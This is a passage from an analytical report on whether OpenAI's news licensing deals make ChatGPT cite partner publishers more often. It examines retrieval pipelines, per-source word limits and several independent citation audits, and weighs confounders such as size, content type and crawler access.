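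Partners could therefore still have an advantage even if ChatGPT treats all articles in its index equally. Suppose two newspapers publish reports on the same court ruling at noon, and only one has a feed. The partner's report may be available to ChatGPT within minutes, even if it is behind a paywall. The other report has to wait for a crawler, which the newspaper must have allowed. At half past twelve, ChatGPT may find only the partner's report. By the evening, both may be in the index with summaries of the same length, which is the situation Resoneo's finding describes. Neither Resoneo nor Mohanadasan measured how long articles take to arrive by each route, so their findings don't show how large the partner's head start is.

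### Limits on how much text an answer may use

A contract may also reduce how much of a publisher's work ChatGPT uses. Resoneo and Salomon analysed 7,782 search results from the API, each of which came with a word limit. An instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing text that guides the model in every conversation, explains what the number does. In the version that Resoneo published in March, the model must not paraphrase more than the stated number of words from a source. The limit stayed the same for a given site and type of result, and it took three values:

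- The default is 200 words, which applies to most of the web.
- Eleven domains have a limit of 100 words. All belong to known licensees, including Le Monde, The Wall Street Journal, Politico, Bild, Condé Nast and Hearst.
- A mixed group has a limit of 25 words. It includes The Guardian, The Washington Post, Bloomberg, ESPN, Corriere della Sera and Der Spiegel.

The 100-word limit looks like a contract term, as Resoneo suggests. Publishers that want readers to click through have good reason to ask for such a limit. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't confirm this. If Resoneo is right, these publishers licensed their work to OpenAI on the condition that ChatGPT use less of it than it would use from an unlicensed site.

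Nobody has explained the 25-word limit. It applies to some publishers with OpenAI deals and some without, and Resoneo found that crawler permissions don't account for it. The Guardian's inclusion is especially odd because OpenAI had promised "extended summaries", and 25 words is about one sentence. Perhaps the app applies a higher limit, or the Guardian's summaries are a type of result with its own limit. The limit fits The Washington Post's deal better, because OpenAI promised attribution and "direct links to full articles", which a short limit doesn't prevent.

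The word limit also isn't the amount of text that reaches the model. Le Monde's limit in the API is 100 words, yet its summaries in the app ran to 180. The model may read more than it is allowed to paraphrase, which fits the wording of the system prompt, or the API and the app may have different rules. The two differed a good deal in the Reuters case. Some limits do apply in the app, where Resoneo saw news summaries stop at 200 words for most sites and at 100 for a few.

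A tighter word limit doesn't necessarily mean fewer citations. The prompt lets the limits add up across sources, so an answer that needs more than 100 words on a story can draw on a second article. In its fast mode, ChatGPT also cited 14.9% of results that arrived without an extract, against 8.2% of those that had one. Resoneo couldn't explain the gap, even after excluding YouTube, Reddit and arXiv, which rarely have extracts. The Guardian and ESPN, both in the 25-word group, are among the sites whose results sometimes arrive without one. OtterlyAI and PressRanger counted 48% more ChatGPT citations for news pages from OpenAI's licensees than for pages from publishers without a deal, so licensees as a group haven't fallen behind other publishers despite the limits.

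### The same question through different pipelines

Being in OpenAI's index helps a publisher only when ChatGPT uses that index. In *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Chris Green, who writes a newsletter on search optimisation, tested how consistently ChatGPT uses the same pipeline for a given prompt. He ran 1,000 prompts ten times each, and 9,946 runs completed. Most prompts used the same pipeline every time, usually the one called labrador, but 11.6% switched at least once.

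Two runs had far fewer sources in common when the pipeline changed between them. The overlap in web addresses, where 1 would mean identical lists, was 0.273 when the pipeline stayed the same and 0.149 when it changed, a drop of about 45%. The overlap in websites fell from 0.265 to 0.155.

Most addresses therefore differed even between repeated runs through the same pipeline, so conclusions drawn from a single answer may be unreliable. The pipeline also may not explain the whole drop, because prompts about current events were more likely to use bright, oxylabs or serp, and results for those prompts change faster anyway. Green collected his data through Bright Data, which probably owns one of the pipelines, and he cautions that his sessions may not represent ordinary users.

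The table compares Green's figures with those from Mohanadasan's 30 conversations and Resoneo's labelled answers. Green's percentages are based on the main pipeline in each run, and the others on individual results. The "instant" mode in Resoneo's data answers in a few seconds, while "thinking" mode reasons for longer and runs more searches.

| Pipeline | Mohanadasan's paid account | Green's automated runs | Resoneo's free accounts, instant mode | Resoneo's paid accounts, thinking mode |
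|---|---|---|---|---|
| labrador | 3.5% | 88.1% | 63.6% | 23.6% |
| bright | 93.8% | 9.9% | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| oxylabs | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| serp | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The mix also depends on the question. On free accounts in instant mode, Resoneo found that labrador supplied nearly all results for stable facts, but only about half for matters that change within the day, such as last night's score or a central bank's decision. Thinking mode on paid accounts got nearly everything from Google for both kinds of question.

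Google's ranking thus determines much of what ChatGPT retrieves for paying users, and an OpenAI contract has no obvious influence on that ranking. OpenAI's own index matters more for free users, who make up more than 90% of ChatGPT's users according to Resoneo's co-founder Olivier de Segonzac in Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack*. He also reports an August test, run after OpenAI had given free users their own thinking mode. The free mode found about as many pages as the paid one, but 74.7% of its results came from labrador, compared with 24.7% for paying users. The labels were gone by then, so Resoneo identified pipelines from the format of the results, a method it says is right about 98% of the time.

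Resoneo's columns in the table exclude results of the type "news", which is why oxylabs is at zero. Resoneo says the articles that partners push to ChatGPT also arrive under that type. The percentages therefore show how often ChatGPT used its own index for ordinary search results, but not how much of its news came from partners.

### The reports of a partner pipeline

ctsd's *OpenAI-Partnerpipeline* (2026), dated 27 October and published by a German IT consultancy, makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's licensing partners have their own pipeline into ChatGPT, which delivers prepared summaries instead of raw text. Its subtitle translates as "who pays is preferred". It argues that unlicensed sources are at a structural disadvantage because they have to rely on ordinary crawling.

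ctsd attributes this to "aktueller Berichtslage", meaning current reporting, and names no journalist, document or test. The trail ends there. The closest published measurement is Resoneo's from July, which contains most of the same parts: a channel for partners, summaries written in advance, and articles that reach ChatGPT without a crawl. But Resoneo found the same kind of summary for hundreds of outlets with no agreement, and said outright that the summaries are not a privilege of licensing. If ctsd's claim descends from that study, it lost the finding that contradicts it along the way.

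OpenAI's announcements may have helped spread the idea. A reader could easily assume that only partners get the "summaries and excerpts" mentioned in the Le Figaro announcement, but the announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI handles articles from other publishers.

ctsd also says that nobody has settled who writes the summaries, whether OpenAI, its partners or the publishers' own staff. Resoneo attributes them to OpenAI. It found that none began with the article's headline and that none could be found word for word on the web, which fits machine rewriting but doesn't identify whose machine. ctsd advises companies to list all their uses of ChatGPT for research within 72 hours. That is a lot of urgency for a claim without a source.

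### The ranking rule stays on the server

This data doesn't include the rule ChatGPT uses to rank its sources. The browser receives only the results that OpenAI's servers have already chosen, so the data doesn't show which pages were rejected earlier. Mohanadasan looked for a score for authority or trust and found none. When he repeated the search in August for his tracker, *ChatGPT* (2026), he also checked the code that runs in the browser and again found none. A score may still exist, since OpenAI has no reason to send it to users. An outside observer couldn't distinguish a bonus for licensed publishers from a neutral ranking that happened to prefer them.

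When several pages support the same statement, ChatGPT shows one and lists the others behind it. In a conversation about lawn mowers, Mohanadasan saw it show Better Homes & Gardens, a title of OpenAI's partner People Inc., ahead of an independent review site. In another, it showed a post on Cloudflare's company blog ahead of coverage of the same story by The Verge, which belonged to OpenAI's partner Vox Media. Two examples are too few to establish whether ChatGPT favors partners on average, but the second shows that it can place an unlicensed page ahead of a partner's on the same point.

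ChatGPT's instructions on sources can't be read either. Mohanadasan found a hidden message called sources_and_filters_prompt in his conversations, but its text was empty by the time it reached his browser. He noticed that ChatGPT often added the word "official" to its searches and attributed this to the message, though it could equally be a habit from training. The message may or may not contain a rule about partners.

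ChatGPT may select some sources before any ranking takes place. By August, its searches could name the websites they targeted, and in Mohanadasan's tracker a single news search named both The Guardian and Sky Sports. If the model tends to name certain newspapers first, they have an advantage that comparing extracts in the index would not reveal. Training on licensed archives might strengthen that tendency, but neither Mohanadasan nor Resoneo tested this.

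OpenAI removed the result_source field on 21 July, and by the next day Resoneo's captures contained no labels. Resoneo noted that a court had dismissed Google's complaint against SerpApi, which scrapes search results, two days earlier, but it had no evidence of a connection. In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. Without the labels, outsiders have to infer from the results whether such a drop comes from a different pipeline or from a new ranking of the same pages.

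## Audits of which news outlets assistants cite

Outsiders can't see ChatGPT's ranking rule, but researchers can audit an assistant by asking it many questions and counting the outlets it links to. Universities, think tanks and a journalism institute have published several such audits since 2024. Unlike many of the firms quoted so far, none of these institutions sells help with AI search visibility. Big newspapers may get links with or without a deal, so the more useful audits compare how often two systems link to the same outlet, or how several assistants answer the same questions.

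### Axel Springer's papers on ChatGPT's website and in the API

*ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, by Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, compares answers to news questions from the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's API. One aim was to find out whether ChatGPT systematically favours publishers with licensing deals. According to The Decoder, the team analysed more than 24,000 answers in German-speaking countries over five weeks. Some prompts were standard questions, and others asked for a broad mix of sources.

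On the website, welt.de was the top source and bild.de came fifth. Both belong to Axel Springer, and a Deutsche Telekom article on the future of search lists Welt and Bild among the titles covered by the OpenAI deal. Together they made up about 13% of references on the website and 2% through the API, where welt.de ranked 61st and bild.de 158th. The difference was statistically significant.

Welt's size, reputation and paywall are the same whichever product cites it, so they can't explain why it ranks sixty places lower in the API than on the website. The cause must lie in how the two products find or choose sources. The licensing deal may be one reason, but the website also cited established news more in general. Public broadcasters supplied 34.6% of the website's sources and only 12.2% of the API's. The API cited little-known sites more often, as well as encyclopedias such as Wikipedia,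 which made up almost 15% of its citations. The broadcasters' share was nearly three times as high on the website as in the API, while the share of the two Springer papers was more than six times as high. A general preference for well-known media would explain some of Springer's advantage, but probably not all of it.

The sixfold figure is less reliable than the ranks. In the API, 60 sites ranked above welt.de, and another 96 ranked between it and bild.de. If the two papers together had 2% of all API citations, the sites above them would have needed more than 100%. The 2% is probably a share of a smaller total, such as citations of news outlets.

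A contract could also produce this pattern without any ranking boost. OpenAI's rights to Axel Springer's articles may cover ChatGPT but not the API, which could also be why Resoneo found Reuters only in the app. That would explain why the API so rarely cites Welt, but it would still be unclear whether the website ranks Welt above its rivals.

Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues summarize their findings more cautiously than the Springer figures might suggest. They report more licensed outlets on the website but "no clear or consistent patterns" in the use of traditional news outlets. The political leaning of the cited outlets was close to the national average, even though two conservative papers ranked near the top.

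When asked for variety, ChatGPT listed 1.9 times as many sites on its website and 1.4 times as many through its API. But the additions included news-pravda.com, which has reported ties to the Russian government, and made-up addresses such as news-site1.com. Readers who ask for sources beyond the few papers ChatGPT cites most may therefore get worse ones.

### German news on five assistants

The Hamburg team tested only OpenAI's products, so its data can't show how often another company's assistant would cite Welt. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, compared assistants from several companies in 2026. Fink & Fuchs, a German communications agency, reports that Agora sent 675 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google AI Overview and Perplexity and collected 4,811 citations of 554 domains. The prompts asked for current news on domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate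 and migration. A typical prompt asked for the day's latest developments on a topic, with links to the sources.

Four of the five assistants cited a public broadcaster most often. Tagesschau.de led in Google AI Overview and Perplexity, ZDFheute.de in Claude, and Deutschlandfunk.de in Gemini. ChatGPT cited Welt.de more often than the other nine sources in its top ten combined. Agora suggests that OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer may be one reason.

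Welt.de received 382 citations across all five assistants in the Fink & Fuchs study, more than any other outlet. ChatGPT produced 777 citations, so Welt.de accounted for at most 49% of them, and it reached that share only if none of the other four assistants cited it. The agency's totals for the five assistants add up to about 4,570 instead of 4,811, perhaps because its figure of "around 700" for Gemini is too low.

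Even without an exact share, Agora's result is hard to explain by Welt's prominence. If Welt were the best-known or most useful source on German politics, the other assistants should have preferred it too. OtterlyAI and PressRanger report that ChatGPT similarly favours OpenAI's partners as a group, which the next section examines.

But an assistant can cite one outlet more than others without a deal. ZDFheute was Claude's top source when Anthropic had no known contracts with news publishers. Fink & Fuchs point out that the broadcasters' sites are free to read, which makes them easier for an assistant to use. Welt's lead in ChatGPT is unusual mainly because it is so large. A uniform boost for Axel Springer's outlets wouldn't fully explain it, because the same deal covers Bild, which came only fifth in the Hamburg count. Welt's articles may suit the questions better than Bild's, or ChatGPT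 may get them in a more usable form.

Welt also seems to have done better in Agora's test than in the Hamburg study, possibly because Agora asked for the day's news, where a partner feed should help most. Neither team tested this explanation, and OpenAI changes its system often enough that the different test dates alone could account for the difference.

Agora also found that Claude repeatedly cited the Pravda network, a Russian disinformation operation, as if it were ordinary news. OECD's *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses* (2026) lists the finding as an AI incident dated 8 July. Anthropic had signed no publishers, but OpenAI's licensing deals haven't kept propaganda out of ChatGPT's answers either. ChatGPT cited news-pravda.com when the Hamburg team asked it for more variety.

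### The Guardian and the BBC in Britain

In October and November 2025, IPPR ran 100 news queries through ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation turned off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the queries, which ranged from politics to celebrities and sport. Google produced an AI Overview for 61 of them. The researchers analysed more than 2,500 links. They looked only at links in the text of an answer and counted a repeated link once (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*).

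| Assistant | Top news source | Share of answers using it | Share of news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

Unlike Welt, the Guardian did about as well on a rival's assistant as on its licensing partner's, so its deal with OpenAI may not explain how often ChatGPT used it. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of answers and Gemini in 53%. With 100 queries, each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points, so that gap is not meaningful. Gemini also gave the Guardian a larger share of news links, and Google's paid pilot for publishers began only after the tests.

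The BBC was missing from both ChatGPT and Gemini but came first on the other two assistants. The Guardian may have taken its place on ChatGPT and Gemini as another large, free British news site. IPPR didn't test this explanation, but it would account for the Guardian's lead on both assistants even without a licensing deal.

The BBC had no known deal with an AI company, yet its share of news links ranged from zero on ChatGPT and Gemini to 41% in AI Overviews. According to Tobitt, publishers could opt out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but at the time they couldn't do the same with AI Overviews. Perplexity cited the BBC heavily, although the BBC's robots.txt file blocks Perplexity's crawlers. Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity replied that it respects robots.txt and has changed its contracts with third-party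 crawlers so that they do too.

ChatGPT's citations of other British outlets don't closely match the list of publishers with OpenAI deals. After the Guardian, its top sources were Reuters, the Independent and the Financial Times. The Financial Times has an OpenAI contract, but whether Reuters has one is disputed. The Independent has no known deal with OpenAI, though FT Strategies, the Financial Times' consulting arm, says it has a relationship with Google through the News Showcase programme. News Corp's contract with OpenAI covers The Sun, but ChatGPT cited it in 1% of answers, compared with 4% for The Telegraph and 3% for GB News.

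IPPR, which campaigns for collective licensing, calls the experiment small-scale. The audit doesn't directly test IPPR's concern that deals could end up "locking out smaller and local news providers", though that concern doesn't depend on the Guardian's case. On average, 34% of an assistant's news citations went to a single outlet. Citations were concentrated this way on all four assistants, including the two whose top source, the BBC, had no deal.

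### Swiss and Canadian outlets

Audits in smaller markets show how assistants use the work of publishers that aren't paid for it. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) studied Switzerland, where they say chatbots use journalism and give publishers little or nothing in return. They wrote 84 prompts about current events, each in German and French. On 15 July 2025, they entered each version twice in the free ChatGPT, for a total of 336 entries. They also ran each version five times through Perplexity's API. None of the prompts asked for sources, but every answer included some, 1,730 in total for ChatGPT and 3,583 for Perplexity.

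Journalism made up 73.2% of ChatGPT's sources and 66.5% of Perplexity's. ChatGPT relied heavily on sources from English-speaking countries, with 23.8% from Britain and 15.5% from the United States, although none of the questions were in English. Perplexity more often cited French and German sites. Even on questions about Switzerland, 16.6% of ChatGPT's sources were British, and Reuters was the most prominent of these. When asked what the Swiss army would spend new money on, ChatGPT cited Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, the Independent and army-technology.com.

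Two of those five, AP and the Financial Times, had signed deals with OpenAI, so the list could reflect those deals. It could equally reflect a preference for English. There is fairly good evidence for such a preference, because ChatGPT also favored English within a single Swiss outlet. Half of its links to swissinfo.ch, an international service of the Swiss public broadcaster, went to articles in English.

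Sites from Germany made up only 7.6% of ChatGPT's sources in this test, even though half the prompts were in German. Axel Springer's Welt and Bild together must therefore have made up less than that, compared with 13% in the Hamburg study. Vogler and colleagues did not sort foreign outlets by licence, so the effect of OpenAI's deals on ChatGPT's answers to Swiss users is unknown.

Crawler access only partly explained which Swiss outlets the chatbots cited. Blick, the public broadcaster SRF and the news site Watson, which placed no restrictions on the chatbots' crawlers, were among the most-cited Swiss outlets. The Neue Zürcher Zeitung, a respected paper that blocked the crawlers completely, was cited twice in the whole study. Yet the Aargauer Zeitung, which also blocked them completely, was ChatGPT's seventh most-cited Swiss outlet. The researchers think ChatGPT may have used headlines and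 short extracts from a search engine. Blocking crawlers is therefore a plausible reason for a publisher's absence from citations, but it doesn't guarantee that absence.

*AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, measured how assistants use Canadian journalism and whether they credit it. Bridgman and Owen first asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. When a story fell within a model's training period, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge of it, and 92% of those responses named no source.

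They then turned web search on and tested 140 articles through each company's API. Depending on the model, 54% to 81% of responses covered enough of the original reporting that many readers would have little reason to visit the newspaper. Of all responses, 52% linked to at least one Canadian site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text, though the models named an outlet in 74% to 97% of cases when the prompt asked for one.

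Bridgman and Owen did not compare licensed with unlicensed publishers, but their results suggest that an unlicensed publisher's reporting can reach readers even when its site gets no link. The models readily covered paywalled stories, mostly because a free outlet had published the same news. A licence to a paywalled article is worth less to an AI company when a search can find the same news for free. Bridgman and Owen ran their tests through the APIs, and the Hamburg results suggest that ChatGPT's website might have cited a different mix of outlets.

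### OpenAI's partners in Poynter's count and Yang's data

In Mahadevan's November 2024 test for Poynter, 68 of the first 100 links went to publishers with OpenAI deals, the most lopsided count. The other 32 included the presidential candidates' campaign sites, Wikipedia, blogs and local broadcasters, so the partners' share of links to news outlets was above 68%.

Mahadevan counted Reuters among the 32 because he knew only of its deals with Microsoft and Meta. A week later, the German technology site Basic Thinking (2024) listed Reuters as one of OpenAI's partners for the new search tool. FT Strategies also records a relationship between Reuters and OpenAI, citing OpenAI's announcement of its Axios deal. Reuters appears near the top of so many of these audits that its classification can change their results.

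For a rough comparison, Mahadevan used the day's most popular Google searches. Google's results came from two local broadcasters, NBC News, CNN, ESPN and The New York Times. ChatGPT offered the New York Post, Reuters and Vogue, two of which belong to partners. It also left out the largest Florida papers when he asked for news from their cities. Poynter owns one of these papers, the Tampa Bay Times, so it had a stake in the story. This was one person's test on one day, and many of the questions were about Florida or the election, so the result is only an early sign that deserved a follow-up.

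Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, used questions that people had asked for their own purposes on AI Search Arena, a site where users compare answers from two AI models and choose the better one. The data covers 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 and 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9%) were to news outlets.

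OpenAI's models spread their news citations over the fewest outlets. Their top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the citations, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Yang also calculated a Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 (every outlet gets the same number of citations) to 1 (one outlet gets them all). It was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity scores higher than Google on this measure because it cited more outlets, 1,430 against 881, and many of them appeared only once or twice.

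Models from the same company cited a much more similar mix of outlets than models from different companies did. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix, similarity was 0.82 to 0.99 within a company and 0.11 to 0.58 between companies. This suggests that the choice of outlets depends more on something a company's models share, such as a search index, than on the individual model. A licensing deal could influence citations through such a shared system, but so could many other factors.

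Yang did not sort the outlets by licence, but his list of the most-cited ones can be compared with the known deals. Eleven of OpenAI's top 20 belonged to publishers that had signed with OpenAI by May 2025, and together they received 39.1% of its news citations. Reuters received another 22.8%, so the partners' share rises to 61.9% if Reuters counts as one. The table gives some of these outlets' shares of each company's news citations. Where an outlet was not in a company's top 20, the entry is the highest share it could have had.

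| Outlet | Deal with OpenAI by May 2025 | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Disputed | 22.8% | 0.9% at most | 1.5% |
| Associated Press | Yes | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Financial Times | Yes | 7.0% | 0.9% at most | 0.8% at most |
| Axios | Yes | 6.7% | 0.9% at most | 0.8% at most |
| Time | Yes | 3.9% | 0.9% at most | 0.8% at most |
| TechRadar | Yes | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
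| BBC | No | 0.8% | 0.9% at most | 3.2% |
| Business Insider | Yes | 0.4% | 0.9% at most | 0.9% |

The Financial Times, Axios and Time are the most suggestive cases. Time's share was at least four times as large on OpenAI's models as on either rival's, and the shares of the Financial Times and Axios were at least seven times as large. Reputation alone doesn't explain that, since Google and Perplexity could have relied on it too. Arena users weren't on ChatGPT's website, so OpenAI's answers presumably came through its developer interface (API). The partners' large shares there don't fit the idea that OpenAI keeps all licensed articles out of the API, though the rules may differ between publishers or have changed since.

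OpenAI's models also cited the largest share of outlets that Yang classed as high-quality, 96.2%, compared with 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. This offers only limited support for the deals, because the differences are small and Yang did not examine whether licensed outlets produced them. He also warns that observational data like his can't pinpoint why a system cites particular outlets.

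AP did far better on OpenAI's models than on Google's, which is puzzling because its announced deal with OpenAI covered training on its archive, while its deal with Google covered a live news feed. However, Basic Thinking also names AP as one of OpenAI's search partners.

Other OpenAI partners showed no visible gain. TechRadar had a larger share on Google's models than on OpenAI's. Business Insider, an Axel Springer title covered by the same contract as Welt, had a larger share on Perplexity's models than on OpenAI's. News Corp has a large contract with OpenAI, but none of its titles were in OpenAI's top 20.

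## Whether the deal or something else explains the gap

ChatGPT cites some of OpenAI's partners far more often than rival assistants do, while other partners have no visible advantage. The contracts may cause the gap, or the partners may share some other quality (a confounder), such as fame, that attracts citations with or without a contract.

### What else could produce the gap

OpenAI's partners tend to be large, but size predicts citations poorly. In *The New Readers*, ElBermawy (2026) analysed 31 million AI citations from October 2025 to July 2026 for Goodie, which sells tools for AI search visibility. The New York Times ranked first in visits but sixth in citations, and CNN ranked second in visits but sixteenth in citations. Axios, with about 23 million visits a month, got more citations than publishers twenty times its size. A study that matched licensed and unlicensed publishers by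 traffic would therefore still compare outlets with unequal chances of being cited.

Content seems to matter more. In June 2026, according to OtterlyAI and PressRanger, 58.8% of AI citations to licensed publishers went to best-of lists, buying guides and product reviews, and only 5.1% went to dated news articles. The study's press release (Press Ranger and OtterlyAI, 2026) gives 46.9% for the same formats, so the exact share is uncertain. Either way, much of the citation gap concerns pages that stay useful for months rather than the day's reporting. Unlicensed sites with such pages, including NerdWallet, Healthline and Bankrate, each got more citations than any licensed publisher except Forbes and TechRadar. Content may also explain why Business Insider comes third in Goodie's ranking of news sites while Politico's share rounds to zero, even though both are covered by the same Axel Springer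 contract.

In *What Gets Cited* (2026), Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar of Sprinklr, a marketing software company, tested how content affects citations under controlled conditions. They gave six language models two product reviews at a time, with invented brand and publisher names, and varied one feature between them. Over 252,000 trials, all six models tended to cite first the page that matched the topic, gave a price, had a recent date or came first in the list of results.

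None of these invented publishers had a reputation or a contract, so large differences in citation can arise without either. But a deal could change two of the features that mattered. A partner feed can deliver newer articles, and an index that ranked partners slightly higher would put them at the top of the list, which is where the models' first citation nearly always came from.

Crawler permission is another possible cause. The New York Times and the Associated Press (AP) both block OpenAI's crawlers, yet in Goodie's sample ChatGPT never cited the Times, while 80% of AP's citations came from ChatGPT, compared with 11.9% of news citations overall. ElBermawy concludes that AP's articles reach ChatGPT through AP's contract with OpenAI. But that contract has run out, and Fortune (2023) reported that it had no provisions for ChatGPT's answers. AP may have a wider agreement that neither side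 has announced, or ChatGPT may find AP's articles through scraped Google results, which don't depend on OpenAI's crawlers. The Times is also suing OpenAI, so OpenAI may have its own reasons to keep the paper out of answers.

Finally, OpenAI chose its partners, mostly prominent English-language organisations (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*).

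Comparing several assistants can rule out only some of these explanations.

| Rival cause | Does a comparison of assistants remove it? |
|---|---|
| Size and reputation | Mostly, if all assistants value them about equally |
| Free access | Mostly, if all assistants handle paywalls in the same way |
| Evergreen content | Partly, since some assistants may favour reviews more than others |
| Crawler permission | No, since publishers set it separately for each company |
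| OpenAI's choice of prominent publishers | Yes for general prominence, no if OpenAI chose outlets that already did well on ChatGPT |

### The premium on ChatGPT and elsewhere

OtterlyAI and PressRanger made the largest such comparison, matching 129.3 million citations from seven AI search products in June 2026 against their list of licensing deals. To keep big publishers from dominating the result, they divided each group's citations by its number of cited pages.

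On ChatGPT, news pages from OpenAI's licensees averaged 10.2 citations, 48% more than the 6.9 averaged by pages from unlicensed publishers. Google AI Overviews cited Google's licensees slightly less than comparable unlicensed publishers, and Perplexity cited its licensees about as often as other publishers.

The 48% includes any advantage that OpenAI's partners would have had without a deal. The more useful figures are for publishers that signed with OpenAI and nobody else. Their pages had a premium of 112% on ChatGPT and an average of 45% on the other platforms. If the 45% reflects their general appeal, ChatGPT should have given them about 1.45 times as many citations per page as unlicensed publishers, or roughly 10. It gave them 2.12 times as many, or nearly 15. Dividing the two ratios gives the home excess, the part of the premium that appears only on the platform of the company that signed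 the deal:

2.12 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.46

These publishers thus got about 46% more citations per page on ChatGPT than their results on other platforms would predict. The other platforms are a control group because a contract with OpenAI gives Google or Perplexity no reason to favour the publishers that signed it. Fame, free access and well-made buying guides should help on those platforms too, so comparing platforms removes much of their effect.

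The same calculation shows little home advantage for the other AI companies. Publishers signed only with Perplexity had a premium six percentage points higher at home than elsewhere, and those signed only with Google had no home advantage. This makes it less likely that any publisher with a deal would show one. But Google had signed few publishers by July, and Perplexity's early contracts shared revenue instead of buying a feed, so those deals may have given the assistants less material to use.

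### Weak points in the calculation

The most serious problem is that the home excess seems to disappear when the comparison includes OpenAI's other licensees. OtterlyAI and PressRanger report a 46% premium for the whole OpenAI group across all seven platforms combined (10.7 citations per page against 7.3), which is almost the same as the 48% premium on ChatGPT. The home excess is also 46%, but this is a coincidence.

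The combined figure includes ChatGPT, which supplied 57.9% of the citations to OpenAI's licensees and 32.4% of those to unlicensed publishers. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI's licensees average about 11.5 citations per page and unlicensed publishers 7.5, a premium of roughly 50% on the other six platforms. This estimate assumes that the combined average counts a page once for each platform that cites it, as the study's list of web addresses does. If so, OpenAI's licensees as a group had no larger premium per page on ChatGPT than elsewhere.

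There is no obvious reason why an OpenAI contract should do less for a publisher that also licenses its work to Amazon or Meta. The difference more likely arises because a few sites dominate the OpenAI-only group. Five media groups received 69% of all citations to licensed publishers, and one of them is Future, the owner of TechRadar and Tom's Guide. If Future had no other deal in June, its review sites could account for much of the 112%, and ChatGPT might cite those sites for reasons unrelated to the contract.

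Counting only pages that already have a citation creates a different problem, because it ignores differences in how many pages get cited. Suppose two newspapers each publish 1,000 articles, and ChatGPT cites 200 from the licensed paper and 100 from the other, citing each of those articles eight times. The licensed paper gets twice as many citations, but the premium per cited page is zero. A partner feed might well have this effect, by making more articles available without increasing how often any one of them is cited.

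The totals suggest that something like this is happening. OpenAI's licensees got about 138 citations on ChatGPT for every 100 they got on other platforms, while unlicensed publishers got about 48. The licensees' ratio is almost three times as high.

But much of this lean could have other causes. The unlicensed group includes publishers that block OpenAI, such as the BBC, and every citation they get from other assistants lowers ChatGPT's share of the group's citations.

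Language may also contribute to the gap. English-language publications received 88.7% of citations to licensed publishers, and ChatGPT favoured English sources in the Swiss audit. Blocking affects the premium per cited page less, because a blocked site with no citations is left out of the average.

The estimate also depends on which platform serves as the control. Microsoft Copilot gives publishers signed by OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity between 61% and 85% more citations per page than unlicensed ones. If OpenAI-only publishers had an 85% premium there, a comparison with Copilot alone would put their excess on ChatGPT at about 15% (2.12 ÷ 1.85). Comparisons with other platforms also can't correct for the possibility that OpenAI signed outlets ChatGPT already tended to cite, in which case that tendency would have led to the contract.

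OtterlyAI and PressRanger say that they also compared each licensed publisher with unlicensed ones of similar citation volume, and that the ChatGPT effect held. They give no figures for this check, and Abu-Fadel points out that they haven't published how they chose comparable publishers. Matching by total volume could hide part of a real effect. If a deal doubles a publisher's ChatGPT citations, its total rises, so it will be matched with an unlicensed publisher that is cited more than it would be without the deal. Matching by citations on other assistants would avoid this.

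All of these figures come from one month, and ChatGPT's citation habits change quickly. Halliday (2026), in *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search*, reports that ChatGPT's citations on questions about brands fell by 41% after OpenAI introduced advertising in February 2026, then recovered by March. OtterlyAI and PressRanger themselves mention a further change on 8 August. Gaps between licensed and unlicensed publishers can also change quickly. In TollBit data reported by Digital Content Next (2026), the share of AI users who clicked through to publishers with direct deals fell from 8.8% to 1.3% during 2025, while the rate for other publishers fell from 0.8% to 0.27%. The licensed group's advantage therefore shrank from elevenfold to less than fivefold. Clicks depend on how an assistant displays links as well as on which links it picks, but a citation premium measured in a single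 month could also be short-lived.

### BuzzStream's smaller gap, and its missing comparison

BuzzStream found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, close to the 22.8% that OtterlyAI and PressRanger reported for June. AP, Google's only confirmed partner by BuzzStream's count, received 0.77% of the news citations in Google's products. The 0.77% isn't directly comparable to the 28.5% because it covers a single publisher.

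A fair test would compare the share of citations that OpenAI's partners received on ChatGPT with the share the same partners received on Google's products, but BuzzStream's Vince Nero gives no figure for Google. He does report that partners of OpenAI or Google made up 2.94% of all news citations. He probably counted each partner only on the platform of the company it had a deal with, in which case the total can't be used to measure the gap. If he had counted partners wherever they appeared, their share outside ChatGPT would be below 3% and the gap would be very large. But Business Insider alone had 2.29% of news citations in the same data, which would leave very little for all the other partners.

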